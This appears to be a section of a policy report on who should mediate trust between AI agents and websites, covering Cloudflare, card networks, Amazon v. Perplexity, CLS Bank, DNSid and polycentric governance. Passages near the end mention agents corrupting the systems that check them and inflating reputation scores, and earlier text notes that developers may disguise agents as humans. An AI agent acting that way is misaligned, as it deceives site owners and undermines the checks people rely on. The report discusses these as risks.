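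Agent Community, a website critical of the scheme, describes Cloudflare as the validator, the policy engine and the analytics source. It concedes that manual vetting keeps the "verified" label trustworthy, but argues that vetting and minimum traffic levels also protect Cloudflare's business. Independent agents would depend on one network's approval. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* argues that when Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers, large companies can pay for access while researchers and startups lose it.

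The defence is that site owners make the final decision. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, present the controls as a way for owners to regain power over their content. An agent missing from the list can still visit any site that allows it. If a fifth of websites used Cloudflare and half of those turned away unlisted agents, an unlisted agent would lose access to a tenth of websites. That would hurt a price-comparison service badly but might not matter to a purchasing agent with 30 suppliers. Blocking by default increases the share of sites lost, because many owners never change the setting.

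Cloudflare also has a good argument that somebody must do this work. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 2026) explains that one agent service can act for millions of people, while a website can identify only the service. If one user misbehaves, the site may have to block everyone who uses it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that would let a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Such an ID makes exclusion more precise, but it could also make people easier to track, especially if they have the same ID at every site.

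A mediator's control can also benefit the public. The programmer Willison (2026) objects that Google uses one crawler identity for both search and AI training, so a site cannot refuse training without disappearing from search. He wonders whether Cloudflare has enough influence to make Google reconsider. Websites acting separately would have little chance of doing that.

### Card networks as mediators

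Visa and Mastercard, whose rules banks and shops had already accepted, announced programmes for agents in the spring of 2025. In outline, the network recognises an agent, replaces the customer's card number with a token that only that agent can use, and sends the purchase to the customer's bank for approval. Visa also builds on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. The card networks and Cloudflare can therefore share a signature format while each decides for itself which agents to recognise.

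Capacity is hardly a concern, since Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, an average of 7,400 a second. Visa's control over payments has attracted much more attention. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Visa for monopolising debit card payments, alleging that over 60% of American debit transactions ran on its network and that its contracts penalised merchants who used rivals. Visa rejects the accusation.

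In return for that power, a card network gives merchants and customers three things that two strangers would struggle to arrange:

- **Fraud control.** A thief who uses a stolen agent key for one small order at each of 30 shops looks like a normal customer to every shop, but not to a network that sees all 30 orders.
- **Liability.** The rules say in advance whether the bank or the merchant bears the loss from a disputed payment.
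- **One place to complain.** A customer contacts their own bank, which pursues the matter through the network, even if the merchant is abroad.

*Trust at Machine Speed* (Chiu, 2025) proposes extending such services to agents' negotiations. Chiu's model is the clearinghouse that began in the 1770s, when bank clerks met at a London tavern to exchange cheques instead of visiting every other bank. A clearinghouse for agents would check their identities and authority, watch for misunderstandings during negotiations, and make sure that both sides carry out the deal. To catch misunderstandings, it would have to follow the negotiation, which would give it far more information than a card network has. Chiu considers the conflict between this oversight and the companies' privacy unsolved.

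### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

Amazon mediates between millions of buyers and sellers, and it also offers its own AI agents. Its dispute with the AI company Perplexity is over whether Amazon can block a customer's chosen agent from its store.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. A signal from Comet that an agent was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

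The appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. It relied on a technical description in a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and other groups, who wrote that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court held that, on these facts, the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers guilty of a crime. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

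The judges limited their ruling against Amazon to the facts of the case and noted that the company may still regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new shopping assistant. A company that runs a website can usually block an agent by technical means, whether or not hacking laws prohibit the agent's access.

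Amazon argues in its defence that agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. These concerns are serious if true, but the judges found that Amazon had limited evidence of security risks from Perplexity's assistant. Only one of the risks its expert listed involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial motive. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider struggle over who controls the relationship with the customer.

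The case exposes a problem for every scheme that asks agents to identify themselves. If shops use identification mainly to turn agents away, developers have a reason to disguise their agents as people. Identification will spread more easily if agents that identify themselves get some right of access.

### Herstatt and the bank that sits between banks

Foreign exchange has the best-documented case of an industry that deliberately created a single mediator and then limited its power.

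Bankhaus Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency speculation. German regulators withdrew its licence at 3:30 pm on 26 June 1974, when it was 10:30 am in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped all payments from its account. The banks that had paid held valid contracts, but they were now creditors of a failed bank for the full amount. Over the next three days, payments through New York's interbank system fell by an estimated 60%, as banks hesitated to pay anyone until they had been paid themselves.

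Any exchange in which one side must go first carries this risk, including a swap of datasets between two agents. It took the currency markets 28 years to introduce a broad remedy. CLS Bank, which began operating in September 2002, settles a trade of €100 million for $110 million in four steps:

1. Both banks send CLS matching instructions.
2. CLS adds up each member's trades for the day and works out the net amount it owes in each currency.
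3. Members pay these amounts into accounts that CLS holds at the central banks.
4. CLS moves the €100 million and the $110 million on its own books at the same moment, or moves neither.

By the mid-2020s CLS was settling more than $7 trillion of payments in 18 currencies on an average day. Unlike most bottlenecks, which add costs, CLS saves its members cash, because netting and related swaps cut what they must pay in to about 1% of that total, or $70 billion.

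The Bank for International Settlements estimated that $2.2 trillion of currency trades a day still carried settlement risk in April 2022, almost a third of the relevant market. Some of these trades involve currencies that CLS does not settle, such as the Chinese renminbi. Adding a currency requires suitable laws, a payment system that is open at the right hours and the consent of its central bank, so CLS cannot do it just by expanding its technical capacity. Other trades could go through CLS but don't. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the German state bank KfW paid it over €300 million under a currency swap. CLS also does not guarantee trades. If one side fails to pay, the other keeps its own currency but must find a new partner, perhaps at a worse price.

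The US Federal Reserve supervises CLS and leads a committee of more than 20 central banks that oversee it jointly. International standards require CLS to do the following, among other things:

- publish its conditions for membership and keep access fair and open
- be able to restart critical systems within two hours of a disruption
- hold enough liquid assets to cover at least six months of operating costs
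- disclose how it manages its risks

US law normally requires the company to notify the Federal Reserve 60 days before making a change that could materially affect the company's risks. Its members are both its owners and its customers, so it has less incentive to overcharge them. Non-member banks have to go through a member bank.

This model would be difficult to apply to agents. CLS needs an account at the central bank of every currency it settles, so each of those central banks can impose conditions on it. A company that verifies agents needs no such permission. CLS also does one narrow job that both parties can define exactly. It does not judge whether a bank is honest or a trade was wise, whereas a mediator for agents might have to decide whether a component was lawful.

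### What each remedy costs

The main ways to limit a mediator's control affect the two costs differently:

| Remedy | Concentrated control | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Open standards under a foundation | Lower, because switching is cheaper | Higher when a flaw needs a quick fix that members must first agree on |
| Several competing mediators | Lower, if participants can use more than one | Lower losses from outages, but more connections to maintain |
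| Shared rules, separate operators | Lower for operators, higher for whoever writes the rules | Lower, because operators share the load |
| Portable credentials | Lower, because ratings and permissions move with the agent | Higher, because the new mediator must check that they are current |
| Non-discrimination duties | Lower power to exclude and to favour one's own services | Higher, because of more applications and disputes |
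| Joint public oversight | Less abuse, but new rivals may find it harder to enter | Fewer outages, but slower changes |

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors find each other and communicate, is now under the Linux Foundation. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, see it as part of an emerging "authority layer" for the internet and want interoperability to keep users from being locked into one agent or platform. An open standard is not enough by itself. For example, anyone can use Web Bot Auth, but Cloudflare still decides who is on its list. Cloudflare's later registry format, an open way to publish where agents' keys are, would at least let others maintain their own lists.

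Competition can fail even with two strong mediators. The UK's payments regulator found that Visa and Mastercard raised their main fees by more than 25% in real terms between 2017 and 2023. Most shops have to accept both cards because some customers carry only one of them, so the networks compete for banks and cardholders but hardly for shops. The same could happen with agents if each buyer's agent works with only one mediator, since a supplier would then need to use every mediator to reach every buyer.

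Portable credentials work well for facts such as a company's name. Reputation is harder to move, because an agent has an incentive to take only its good ratings. The agent's previous mediator should therefore sign the complete record, including any complaints, and the agent should be able to show it elsewhere without asking that mediator for permission again.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids designated "gatekeepers", including Amazon's marketplace, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers. It does not expressly require them to admit outside shopping agents. A law that did would have to let a shop refuse dangerous agents, which would give the shop a reason to call its competitors' agents dangerous. Requiring the shop to apply the same published tests to its own agent would make that harder. A duty to admit outside agents would also give them a reason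 to identify themselves honestly.

### DNSid and the domain name system

The domain name system has long combined shared rules with separate operators. When someone enters a web address, their computer may have to ask a chain of servers where to find the site. ICANN coordinates the top of the system, and twelve independent organisations run the root servers, all of which provide the same data. Below them, a registry keeps the list of names with a given ending, such as .com, and companies called registrars sell those names to the public. Computers store the answers for a while, so most requests never reach the root.

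Competition between registrars has worked. In the late 1990s Network Solutions was the only company selling .com names, at $35 a year. After ICANN opened sales to others in 1999, many sellers eventually charged around $10, and owners could move a name between registrars. But .com still has only one registry, now run by the American company Verisign. A company that has printed its .com address on every product can't move it to another registry, which is why the contracts limit what Verisign may charge.

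The Next Web reports that DNSid, developed by Innovation Labs, would tie each agent's lasting identity to an existing domain name and support it with cryptographic proof. Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body and is testing the system with several unnamed cloud companies. It says it will not hold the registration data itself.

The proposal does well on the bottleneck, because domain lookups already work at enormous scale and no new central server has to approve each deal. It also limits the developer's power to watch, since somebody else holds the data. How easily a company can switch providers depends on who owns the domain name its agent uses. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent is called buyer.manufacturer.example, the manufacturer can move it to a new cloud provider and keep its identity. If the name belongs to the provider, the agent loses its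 identity when it moves, much as people lose an email address when they change internet company.

The registry, and the government that can give it orders, still control the name itself. In 2012 American prosecutors seized bodog.com, a gambling site that had registered its name through a Canadian company, by getting a US court order against Verisign, the .com registry. An agent could lose its identity in the same way. Names also expire, and whoever buys an old name could inherit the trust attached to it unless counterparties check that the keys haven't changed unexpectedly.

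Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and would benefit if every company with agents needed more domain names. That is a weaker conflict of interest than Cloudflare's, because a company could choose a name from a competing registry. DNSid also does less, because it leaves others to vet companies and settle complaints.

### Many authorities and no one in charge

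In polycentric governance, several independent authorities operate within the same domain. Reid and colleagues apply the term to agents on the open internet that voluntarily adopt common standards. Such an agent must be able to connect to infrastructure it trusts, find others that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. The infrastructure might include identity registries, reputation systems and lists of tools.

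The arrangement reduces control only if counterparties accept more than one authority. If a supplier insists that an agent appear in three registries, any of three companies can exclude it, instead of just one. If any single registry is enough, the most careless one decides who gets in, as with web certificates. A supplier can avoid both problems by requiring two out of three. Suppose each registry wrongly rejects 2% of honest agents and wrongly accepts 5% of dishonest ones, independently of the others. The supplier would then turn away only 0.12% of honest agents and admit 0.7% of dishonest ones, though agents would have to apply several times. The benefit disappears if the registries copy each other's decisions, which is hard to detect from outside.

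Reid and colleagues are cautious about polycentric governance because most of the infrastructure is immature and agents may corrupt the systems meant to check them. They cite UK AI Security Institute research on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship does not make a tool bad, but an open directory may have nobody responsible for removing a tool that secretly copies data. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry with many operators, in which agents would have reputation scores. Agents could inflate those scores much as they can under ERC-8004, and no operator would be responsible for the result.

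Polycentric governance has no authority to convene participants, so participation is voluntary and coverage is never complete. This weakens the power to exclude but makes verification harder.

### Does dividing mediation help fraudsters?

Defenders of large mediators object that every division destroys information. A simple model supports them. Suppose a single mediator normally sees μ orders an hour for a certain part, with random variation, and a fraud adds *f* more. The fraud stands out from the usual variation by a factor of

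*z* = *f* / √μ

If *m* mediators share the orders equally, each receives *f*/*m* fraudulent orders and an average of μ/*m* normal ones, so the deviation each sees falls from *z* to *z*/√*m* standard deviations. With 100 normal orders and 30 fraudulent ones, a single mediator sees a deviation of 3, which would justify an alarm. If four mediators share the same orders, each sees a deviation of only 1.5, which often happens by chance.

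The mediators can recover the lost signal by adding up their counts, and secure multi-party computation lets them do this without showing each other the individual counts. This works for simple totals that they have agreed on beforehand, but less well for a new kind of fraud, which an analyst might notice only by looking through all the orders. A single mediator also makes some mistakes worse, because a false alarm shuts an honest company out everywhere at once.

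A separate objection is that when an order passes through an identity registry, a payment company and a marketplace, each can blame the others if something goes wrong. EU payment law addresses a similar problem. When customers report a payment they did not authorise, their own bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day, even if another company initiated the payment. The bank can then recover the money from that company if it was at fault. A federation could protect suppliers and buyers in the same way by requiring the mediator each of them chose to compensate them first. Each mediator would then need enough capital to pay claims before recovering any money, which would keep out some of the small competitors that could otherwise limit the power of the large ones.
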